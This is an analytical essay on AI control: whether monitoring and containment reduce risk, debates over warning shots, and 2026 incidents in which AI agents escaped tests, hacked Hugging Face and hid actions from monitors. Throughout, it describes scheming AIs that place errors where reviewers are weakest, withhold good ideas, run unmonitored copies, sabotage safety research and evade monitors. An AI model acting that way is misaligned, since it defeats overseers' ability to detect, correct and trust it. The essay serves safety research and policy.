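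Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments but stress that a gap remains, because people can't directly measure how well an AI does a task if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Existing methods for breaking a hard judgement into easier ones also don't show how to recombine findings that share hidden assumptions. Carlsmith says that even a safety case for his expert-level AI would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into a judgement of risk. So the kind of work he thinks people are worst at judging comes just before the decision to trust the AI.

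### When the researcher may also be a schemer

The slop argument has so far assumed that the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. If it is, control matters more. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A manager's checks may catch innocent bugs but miss those the employee has deliberately hidden, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee is honest. A scheming AI could place its errors where reviewers were weakest, or withhold good ideas.

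This is why Shlegeris counts getting useful research from a scheming AI as part of control. Control researchers had mostly studied how to stop sudden catastrophes, which is technically simpler, but he said they hoped to work more on getting useful research. He gave the example of an AI that might occasionally lie about the numerical answer to a question that would take a person eight hours. He suggested asking the AI to justify its answer, then rewording the question and asking it again. He thought even a genius would struggle to give matching explanations for the same false answer.

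Wentworth replied that a good lie would use a natural mistake, such as one that most experts already make. The AI could repeat that mistake every time, however anyone worded the question. An honest AI might do the same because its training had rewarded it for agreeing with experts. Wentworth claimed only that repeating the question wouldn't solve the problem, not that the problem was unsolvable.

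Work on slop and work on control overlap here, because a method that could find a mistake shared by the AI and its reviewers would be useful whether or not the AI had made it on purpose. Most of the control measures described earlier can't find such mistakes, because they look for harmful actions, and a flawed research paper may involve none. A developer that wants to rely on AI for safety research therefore needs evidence that its reviewers can find serious errors in that research. It could get some by planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues propose.

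## Could control raise the risk by suppressing early warnings?

If Wentworth is right, control does little good because most of the danger lies elsewhere. Jan Kulveit went further in March 2025, arguing that control could make a catastrophe more likely by preventing smaller failures that might have persuaded people to act. He describes his short essay, *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, as "mostly a guess how things play out".

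### How preventing a small failure could lead to a large one

If developers are doing reasonably well at alignment, Kulveit thinks control won't have much effect either way. If they are failing, he thinks control makes moderately large warning shots less likely but raises the chance of both complete takeovers and warnings too weak to change anything.

Kulveit argues that society's existing defences make it hard for any single agent to seize power, for example by overthrowing the Chinese government. An AI that escaped from its developer would still face those defences. So he thinks that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, the rest of society would stop it even without control, but later and after some visible damage. That damage would serve as a warning shot, and people might then take serious action, such as bringing the leading AI companies into line with the public interest.

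A failure that a company stops internally would have much less effect. Kulveit expects the company to announce, in vague terms, that its safety systems worked as designed. The company would have strong reasons to play the incident down, because a vivid account of what nearly happened could threaten its survival.

Control also changes which AIs succeed in seeking power. Kulveit thinks seeking power secretly is much harder than doing so openly, and that even quite clever AIs would make mistakes when they tried to hide it. Without control, people could see afterwards what such an AI had done. Control would stop these AIs, so only stealthier and more intelligent ones would succeed. Kulveit would rather have the inevitable problems come from less capable systems.

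He compares this with aviation safety. People in the industry often knew about a problem, but governments and international bodies acted only after it had killed someone. Accidents led to public regulation of safety, which some companies had previously neglected.

His other comparison is with a dam that can hold the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the flood that comes once in fifty. People see that the river no longer floods, so they build houses beside it. When the large flood arrives, it destroys more than it would have before, and the dam may burst and make it worse. A fifty-year flood has a 2% chance of happening in any year, so the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 45%.

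The dam does harm by encouraging people to take greater risks, which is slightly different from depriving them of a warning. Control could do both, because a company whose safeguards had stopped every minor incident would have less evidence that its AI was misaligned and might also give that AI more important work.

Kulveit objects to only some attempts to confine AI, because he thinks methods based on mathematical proof or theory are more likely to keep working on more capable systems. In the comparison, they would be closer to a dam built for the fifty-year flood.

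### When control would do net harm

Whether Kulveit is right depends on three quantities. Let a be the risk of catastrophe that control removes now, s the amount by which control lowers the chance of an effective public response, and d the risk that such a response would have removed. Control does net harm if

s × d > a

Suppose control removes 2 percentage points of risk now, and an effective public response would remove 10. If control lowers the probability of that response by 0.3, it adds 3 points of expected risk, so overall risk rises by 1 point. If it lowers the probability by only 0.15, it adds 1.5 points, so overall risk still falls by 0.5 points. The two effects balance when control lowers the probability by 0.2.

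Since s can't be more than 1, control can do net harm only if d is larger than a. Kulveit's argument is therefore strongest for weak AIs, which can embarrass a company or damage a business but have little chance of causing a catastrophe. For those AIs, a is close to zero, so losing even a modest public response could outweigh it. As AIs become more dangerous, a rises and the argument gets weaker, unless control stops working on them.

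### Failures that nobody outside would notice

In a reply below the essay, Ryan Greenblatt takes the concern seriously but doubts that control does net harm. He thinks it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it and hope that an AI would do something bad enough to alarm people but not bad enough to raise the risk of catastrophe very much.

Greenblatt asked Kulveit to name events that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that would carry little risk of catastrophe themselves. The clearest case he could think of was an AI that had less than a 1% chance of disempowering people, but could escape and gather some influence, and whose best strategy would cause obvious damage. He thought this combination unlikely, because an AI seriously seeking power would usually keep quiet until it had a good chance of success.

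Greenblatt thought such an AI might instead run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage safety research, manipulate people to make a later takeover easier, or escape and then wait. Of these, he thought only an escape could provoke a much stronger public reaction if people discovered it late. Nobody outside the company would notice the others, and an escape might go unnoticed too.

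In terms of the condition, Greenblatt thinks s is small and could even be negative, because control includes the monitoring that finds the evidence. He also thinks a is large, because an AI with unmonitored access to much of a company's computing power could ruin any alignment research still under way.

Kulveit answered that a company's safety team and the public are different audiences. He didn't expect any of the leading companies to shut down if it caught its newest model sabotaging its work. He cited Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its erratic behavior in 2023 alarmed people outside the AI companies, some of whom campaigned to "free" it. Kulveit thought proper control measures would have prevented all of that. Greenblatt didn't think Sydney had done much to motivate a public response, and didn't expect more incidents like it.

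This exchange stems from a disagreement about how failures will be distributed. Kulveit expected a fairly smooth range from small incidents to large ones, and distrusted arguments that list an AI's possible strategies and reason from the list. Greenblatt expected few publicly visible accidents, especially fatal ones, until it was too late for the warning to help. Another commenter thought society would barely react to strange incidents of any kind and would respond only once many people were losing their jobs.

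Disclosure could reduce the disagreement. Suppose there is a 30% chance, without control, that a failure becomes public and brings an effective response. With control, the company catches the AI first, and there is a chance t that it gives the public a full account. If a full account has a 20% chance of bringing the same response, then

s = 0.30 − 0.20 × t

If a is 2 points and d is 10, as before, controls do net harm at a company that never discloses what it catches, where s is 0.30, but are worth having at one that always discloses it, where s is 0.10. The controls break even when t is 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show how the same controls could raise or lower the total risk depending on what the company tells people. In Kulveit's comparison, the people by the river would build more cautiously if the dam's owners published how high the water had risen behind it.

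### Is it acceptable to leave the harm unprevented?

One commenter called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. The commenter accepted that standing aside might be right in rare cases, if intervening would make something like extinction more likely, but argued for a strong presumption against it because people who plan around the mistakes they expect others to make can easily deceive themselves.

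Kulveit said he wasn't advocating that anyone deliberately create a warning shot. The commenter replied that Kulveit was still advocating that people not prevent one, and changed the dam comparison. In the new version, there are already houses by the river, a flood is coming, and somebody who could protect them decides not to, for fear that people will build more houses there later.

The formula counts only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out harm to people from smaller failures. Even if s × d were slightly larger than a, a developer would have to explain to those people why it had withheld protection based on a guess about how politicians would react.

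Greenblatt questioned Kulveit's consistency, arguing that if escapes are useful because they alarm people, publishing the full workings of a highly capable AI for anyone to run should be even more useful, since it would cause similar disorder and also help researchers. Greenblatt thought there was a coherent case for doing this, but expected it to kill a great many people and make slowing AI development almost impossible.

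### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument that doesn't depend on how the public reacts. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only delay the fall, so she would fall from higher up. The onlooker should refuse, because a fall from four feet will break a few bones, but a higher one may kill her.

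Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

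Together these claims imply that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

They consider three kinds of response. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators reject the second and propose measures that would reduce the harm from a failure, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues put the containment of AI in this group. Holists accept that safety measures may make the first failure worse but object to judging the measures by that failure alone. People might learn from it, for example, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm.

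Cappelen and colleagues think three features of AI count against all of these responses. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also becomes increasingly hard to achieve, because preventing harm takes precision, while power alone is enough to cause it. And even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes get ahead of safety, and a temporary lapse would do more damage the later it came.

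The first premise is much stronger than anything Kulveit assumes. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a later one does 10. A measure that only delays the failure makes the damage ten times worse, but one with a 95% chance of preventing failure altogether reduces the expected damage to 0.5 units. Advocates of control hope to hold early transformative AI only until something better is ready, so they don't have to accept that failure is certain. On these figures, though, control would have to lead to lasting safety more than 90% of the time to be worthwhile.

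Both calculations also assume that the early failure would be the only one. If the climber falls from four feet and starts again, withholding the chalk has gained nothing, and she suffers both falls. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that one should save the village if the other attacks will happen regardless, but point out that losing it might lead the town to protect itself. Their argument therefore depends, like Kulveit's, on the public changing course after an early failure.

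### What the companies did after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of whether the public changes course. They resemble the case Greenblatt thought unlikely: AI agents escaped and did visible damage without coming near a takeover, though they seem to have been pursuing test scores rather than power. OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the world, according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On this point, Kulveit's view that there would be a smooth range of incidents has held up better than Greenblatt's expectation that the public would see few accidents.

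The sequence of events at OpenAI also supports Kulveit. Staff noticed several signs of trouble before the attack but did not stop the tests for long. The large response came after the break-in became public. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and let outside investigators in. Anthropic searched its own records, and at the end of August it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

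OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision followed an internal finding, so private evidence can change what a company does, at least once the public is paying attention.

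The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments, and it resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws they found. So OpenAI responded to a failure of control mostly by improving its controls, which in Kulveit's comparison amounts to raising the dam. That may have been sensible, but it is a smaller change than the one he hopes a warning shot would bring.

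Other evidence favours Greenblatt. The public learned of the break-ins by Anthropic's models only because Anthropic had looked for them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That month METR and Redwood Research also published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. All of this public evidence came from people searching for problems, as Greenblatt said it would. But much of the searching began after Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in.

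### How governments and voters reacted

In September the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with its main point. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before major incidents occurred. She wrote this two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack wasn't major enough to make such legislation likely.

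Trump still held this position on 19 November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's term for AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). But on 29 September six technology companies had signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

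In October a new federal task force told AI companies to report and remedy security incidents. Its first action followed the discovery that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications to the State Department during testing, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no enforcement method or penalty had been specified.

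The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had taken no formal action against either company by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

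Congress moved more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, and he and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two weeks later, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

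One bill shows how a warning can lead lawmakers to propose a remedy that doesn't address its cause. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began inside a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had never released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

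The states have gone further. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. Two days later Arizona's attorney general said the state had begun a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over fears that uncontrolled agents had got into banks.

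Voters may still force a larger response. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll didn't distinguish fear of rogue agents from anger about data centres. Voters in many places also restricted data centres through ballot measures. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

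### What this implies for the condition

The reactions of 2026 were larger than Greenblatt's argument suggests, but they have not yet brought the kind of change Kulveit's argument depends on. Several officials treated the incidents as ordinary corporate negligence. California's attorney general dismissed talk of rogue AI and blamed OpenAI's culture. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said company logs showed systems carrying out their instructions, not acting on their own. Treating the incidents as negligence may lead companies to test their models more carefully, but it gives them little reason to solve alignment or delay superintelligence.

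That matters for d, the risk that a public response removes. If a moderate warning shot leads only to better security and some lawsuits, d might be 2 points instead of 10. If a is also 2 points, control could not do net harm, whatever the value of s. Kulveit could answer that the July agents posed almost no risk of catastrophe, so a was close to zero and even a weak response was worth more than preventing the attack. That is a fair judgement about one incident. But a company can't easily build safeguards that stop dangerous escapes but allow harmless ones, and it needs practice with its safeguards before it has to rely on them.

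A better remedy is to keep the control measures and make companies disclose what the measures catch. The record on disclosure is poor so far. California alleges that OpenAI officials told investigators of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing, but refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation, and OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face attack has been extensive and transparent. In September it had published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to put transparency first even when an incident's importance was still unclear.

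If control is worth having only when the public hears about what it catches, disclosure is as essential as monitoring. A developer that relies on control should therefore commit in advance to publishing the serious attempts its safeguards stop, with enough detail for outsiders to judge how bad they could have been. It should also let someone else check that it has published all of them.

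## Can the organisations that run the controls be relied on?

Safeguards work only if the company is willing to maintain them, just as a promise to publish what they catch is useful only if the company is willing to keep it. For as long as a plan relies on control, somebody has to read the alerts, refuse exceptions when a deadline is close, and stop the AI when an alert looks serious. A control evaluation can show that a set of measures would have worked on the day of the test, but not whether the company will still be running them properly a year later.

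### Safety as work that has to continue

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an approach to safety that suits this problem. She treats safety as keeping a whole system, including the people and organisations in it, within set limits. An accident happens when those people and organisations fail to keep the system within its limits, which is possible even if every part works as designed. Investigators using older methods look for the part that broke. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's method to AI.

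An analyst using the method first lists the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back to them. The last step is to look for unsafe control actions, including failures to act, and ask why somebody might take them. The simplest structure has a controller with a picture of what is happening and a rule for deciding what to do, sensors that keep the picture up to date, and a means of acting on the decision. Any of these can fail, and a delay anywhere can make a correct decision useless.

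On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI worked and raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. The company believed at the time that its agents had no way onto the internet. A red team that tested only the security tool would have recorded a success.

Barrett and colleagues also use the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Control research is mostly about the active kind, but a scheming AI can undermine control much more easily at a company that has drifted into the passive kind.

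Barrett and colleagues limit their study to a simple structure with one controller, and leave multi-agent systems and self-improving AIs for later work. They call it an open question whether their framework applies to superintelligence. They also point out that an AI can be both a controller and the thing being controlled, which is already the case at any company that uses AI to monitor AI.

### Why staff might leave a dangerous system running

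People who depend on a system, or profit from it, have reasons to keep it on. A simple rule shows how this can defeat a safeguard that works. Let q be the chance that an alert is genuine, C the cost to the company of stopping the AI, and L the company's loss if the alert is genuine and it carries on. The company saves money by stopping only if

q > C / L

Suppose that stopping an AI costs a company $1 million and a real incident would cost it $100 million. The company should then stop the AI for any alert that is more than 1% likely to be genuine. A year later, the AI does much of the company's work and stopping it costs $20 million, so the company should stop it only if an alert is more than 20% likely to be genuine. The monitor hasn't changed, but the company may no longer stop the AI for most of its alerts.

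The company's loss also leaves out harm to other people. If a real incident would do $1 billion of damage in total, it would be best overall to stop whenever an alert has at least a 2% chance of being real. Between 2% and 20%, the company would save money by continuing, but other people would bear most of the risk.

Individual staff on call at night face similar incentives, even though they don't do this calculation. Letting a run continue after an alert will usually turn out to be right, and an engineer who stops an important run for a false alarm will have to explain it the next morning. Dependence can also affect q, because staff who use the AI all day and find it helpful may come to think alerts about it are rarely genuine.

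The effect on f, the chance that control fails against a scheming AI, can be large. If d is the chance that the monitor detects an attack and s is the chance that staff then stop it in time, and if the AI succeeds whenever nobody stops it, then

f = 1 − d × s

With d and s both at 95%, f is about 10%. If s falls to 60%, f rises to 43%, and improving the monitor until it detects 99% of attacks only lowers f to about 41%. A company can estimate s by running unannounced drills, but a drill on an ordinary day is weak evidence of what managers would do in the week before a major release.

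### How much effort to expect from a company

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes several levels of effort that AI companies might make. The highest is the one people usually have in mind when they discuss safety cases. He takes it to mean less than a 1% chance that the company's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the AIs are trying hard to get past the safeguards. The two limits match if there is a 20% chance that the AIs are trying, which is the value of p in the earlier examples. Below that level are reasonable companies in a great hurry, and then hurried companies that are also unwilling to put much work into safety.

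He doesn't expect the highest level. Writing for Redwood Research, he estimated a more than 50% chance that no leading company will follow a plan backed by clear evidence that it would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. The forecast applies if somebody builds AI that surpasses human abilities within five years. He has become more pessimistic about strong regulation, and says all the AI companies consider the caution he has proposed too expensive.

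Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, partly because scheming is hard to rule out. He also thinks no company is likely to secure itself against the most capable states within four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity. So even a willing company might fail to meet the standard if AI advances quickly.

The standard is less strict than it looks for a plan that relies on control for a long time, because a risk of 1% a year compounds to about 9.6% over ten years.

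### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five strategies by the political will they need and the lead time they allow for safety work. The last column below also draws on later plans by Greenblatt and others, and the entry for Plan B is an inference.

| Plan | Political conditions | Time for safety work | Role of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | The first stage, while researchers work on alignment |
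| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | The main protection while developers use the lead |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | The main protection until AIs take over the safety work |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Very little | Cheap measures that colleagues will tolerate |
| E | Almost nobody is trying | None | Almost none, as the priority is to raise political will |

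The shorter the lead, the more AI would have to speed up safety research. In the earlier example, with thirty years of research and three months of setup, ten years would be enough if AI made the research just over three times faster. Under Plan B, developers would need a speed-up of about eleven times with a three-year lead, or forty times with one year. Under Plan C, they would need sixty times with a nine-month lead. With two months, no speed-up would be enough, because setup alone takes three months.

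Under Plan A, control measures would have to work for longest, but under easier conditions. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained the safety strategy in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers would first build strong control systems, with independently trained AIs monitoring each other and teams constantly testing the defences. They would then try to produce honest AIs at the level of top human experts and have them do alignment research. Because the agreement stops general AI capabilities at about that level, the safeguards would not have to contain a stronger AI every few months. The pause could last indefinitely if nobody solved alignment.

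Plan C has no such agreement. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan by Greenblatt and a colleague for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company uses control while its AIs become more capable, then pauses at the first AI that could take over the safety work if it were trustworthy. The company then spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy.

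Control might stop working before the company gets that far. Greenblatt and his colleague would probably have the company continue anyway and accept some risk of losing control, because a more capable AI gives more valuable help and the company has only a few months. That makes sense given their assumptions, but the company would then be knowingly relying on safeguards that it could no longer show to work. According to the roadmap, an AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

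They also expect real companies to do worse, by building more capable AI too quickly and keeping people nominally in charge for too long. The result would be passive loss of control at the level of a whole company, where people lose control because they are too slow to follow what is happening, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Greenblatt's first estimates of the risk of AI takeover ranged from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, with about 45% under Plan D. He has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%. Some campaigners for AI regulation cite the gap between Plans A and D as evidence that political will is now in shorter supply than research.

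Shlegeris has said something similar. He used to think that preventing misalignment would take a profound new insight. He now thinks that perhaps forty measures, none especially hard, would together remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practices found across the industry would score 59%. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 points without any new research, which supports the campaigners. Copying competitors would not close the remaining 41-point gap to a full score.

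Critics of this view reasonably reply that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that political will can't substitute for a method. Campaigners answer that a hard problem is a reason to want more time, and that only political will can secure it. They add that AI may speed up research without speeding up agreement between people, so reaching agreement would account for more of the delay. Both sides could be right about different periods. For early transformative AI, advocates of control rely on techniques that already exist, so willingness to use them is plausibly scarcer than technical knowledge.

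Greenblatt's estimates also suggest that the easiest political change may matter as much as the hardest. Moving from Plan E to Plan D, which takes a few committed people inside a company, goes with a 30-percentage-point fall in risk. Moving from Plan D to Plan A, which takes an international agreement, goes with a 26-point fall, using his later figure for Plan A. These are personal judgements, and a company that employs such people may be safer for other reasons too. The estimates explain why Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%.

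### A pledge that did not last

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

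Anthropic gave several reasons. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

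Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, so the company has not abandoned its policy altogether. Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

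The company's main argument is somewhat persuasive. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, total risk may rise even though the careful company's own AI has become safer. Under the pledge, Anthropic alone would have borne C in the stopping rule.

A company that accepts this argument has a reason to continue however dangerous its own AI becomes, as long as a competitor is close behind. But a pledge to pause is most useful when competition gives the company a lot to lose by pausing, since a company with little to lose would not need a pledge.

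Greenblatt and his colleague consider the opposite choice in their roadmap. A leading company could stop building more capable AI, let others overtake it, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever takes the lead. They think this could be the right thing to do. One objection is that the new leader might not use the research, but they warn that a company has a selfish reason to believe that objection. They also think chief executives would be very unlikely to agree to the plan.

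For control, this matters most after a company catches an AI scheming. Advocates hope the developer would then shut the system down, but Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge could apply equally then if its competitors were still training their own models. Catching an AI scheming would give the company stronger evidence than anything it had in February 2026, and might persuade competitors or governments to stop too. If they didn't, the company would have to accept falling behind in order to shut its system down.

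Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work after the incidents of 2026, so a company can stop without having pledged to. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, while Plan C requires a company to give up months. A safety case can't rely on a developer's willingness to stop if the developer can withdraw the commitment when stopping becomes expensive.

### Cheap measures for unwilling companies

Advocates of control answer that their methods suit a world with little political will better than most alternatives. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines a company that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take scheming seriously, though ten of its staff do. Those ten can gather evidence of risk, add safeguards, and do alignment research, as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

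Shlegeris imagines the team of ten having about 3% of the company's computing power, so its safeguards can't use much. They also can't make other people's work harder, because the company will remove any that do. The team can still build something complicated if no one outside the team has to deal with the complexity. Sympathetic people outside the company could help by developing methods that the team could adopt without much work.

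Several people replied that such measures hardly exist. One commenter, drawing partly on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder, since even finding out what another team is running means interrupting somebody. This commenter expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the computing power, though that might be enough for useful work. Others thought the company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important project to a small trusted group that excluded the ten.

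The sceptical commenter made one exception, for monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact. This would affect few people's work, and the company might find the results useful for other reasons.

This exception shows how much can be achieved with measures that demand little of the company. Monitoring after the fact can show that an AI has misbehaved, which might change minds inside the company or outside it, but it can't stop an attack that is over before anyone reads the log. In the formula above, such measures can raise d, the chance of detection, but have much less effect on s, the chance that staff stop the AI in time. Stopping the AI demands more of the company, and ten people with little influence are unlikely to have the authority to order it.

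The advocates' answer is therefore a good reason to do control research, since it helps to have cheap measures ready if companies will adopt no others. But it gives little reason to rely on control as the main barrier, because the conditions that make cheap measures attractive are also those in which a company is least likely to act on what the measures detect.

### Who holds the controls

A company could also run its controls well and use the AI for bad ends. Controllable AI gives power to whoever controls it, who may be only a handful of people. Kokotajlo worries about "a few giant armies of supergeniuses" under a few chief executives or one president. He thinks AIs from one to three companies could take over most jobs, with the companies choosing the AIs' values in private. He also thinks these companies could influence elections with slightly biased chatbots without anyone noticing. Nuclear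 weapons, he says, are of much less use to a president who wants to become a dictator at home.

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Replacing them with AI workers could remove that check. Control measures could make this worse, because they can't distinguish bad refusals from good ones unless someone has decided which are bad. A monitor that catches an AI sabotaging its developer's research could also catch an AI trying to warn the public about an illegal order, and in both cases the people who run the monitor decide what happens next.

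Some plans for safe AI come close to this danger. Greenblatt and his colleague list ways the leading project might prevent others from building a misaligned superintelligence. These include sharing a cheap alignment method with everyone, lobbying the government to bar competitors, sabotaging those competitors, and having the leading company take over the world. Listing these options doesn't amount to recommending them, but anyone who succeeded in controlling such a powerful AI would have all of them available.

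This belongs in r, the term in the earlier formula for risk from causes other than scheming. Better control may lower p × f but also raise r, if it lets a company give its AI more powerful work to do for the company's owners.

The risk that people will misuse an AI they control is serious, but it doesn't show that weaker control would be safer. An AI that nobody can control would not reliably refuse bad orders, and it might take power for itself. Alignment carries the same risk of misuse, perhaps a greater one, because an AI that fully shares its owner's goals would never refuse the owner's orders. Many control measures also restrict what an AI can access, which limits both what a would-be dictator could do with it and what it could do by scheming.

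Control measures can also restrict the people in charge. A log of what an AI did also records what somebody asked it to do. If outsiders can read the log, or if serious actions need approval from people in different organisations, the AI's owners can't easily give secret orders. But a company is unlikely to set up controls on its own leaders unless somebody forces it to.

Kokotajlo's remedy is to spread AI widely. Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods and what they do in their research data centres, so that people could see what values went into an AI and other companies could catch up. But every new holder of powerful AI has to run its controls properly, so the risk of a failure somewhere grows with the number of holders. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then about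 6% with three holders and about 33% with twenty. Plan A reduces this risk by holding AI at a level where people can still check it, and by letting each country verify what the others are doing. Without such an agreement, spreading AI more widely would increase the number of companies where control could fail.

The plan may also underestimate governments. One reader commented below the announcement of *AI 2040* that it leaves out the possibility that the US government could use its existing legal powers to take over the AI companies. The government would then run the controls and might also be responsible for checking how they were used.

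### Checks from outside

An outside checker can help with both problems because it has less reason to keep the AI running and less to gain from the AI's power. In Leveson's terms, it is a second controller. It needs accurate information, enough understanding to interpret it, and some way to act.

The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI had the first two, within limits, but it began after the attack was over. One proposal is to place evaluators inside companies permanently, so that they could see alerts as they arrived and watch how managers responded. Their observations would be the best available evidence about s.

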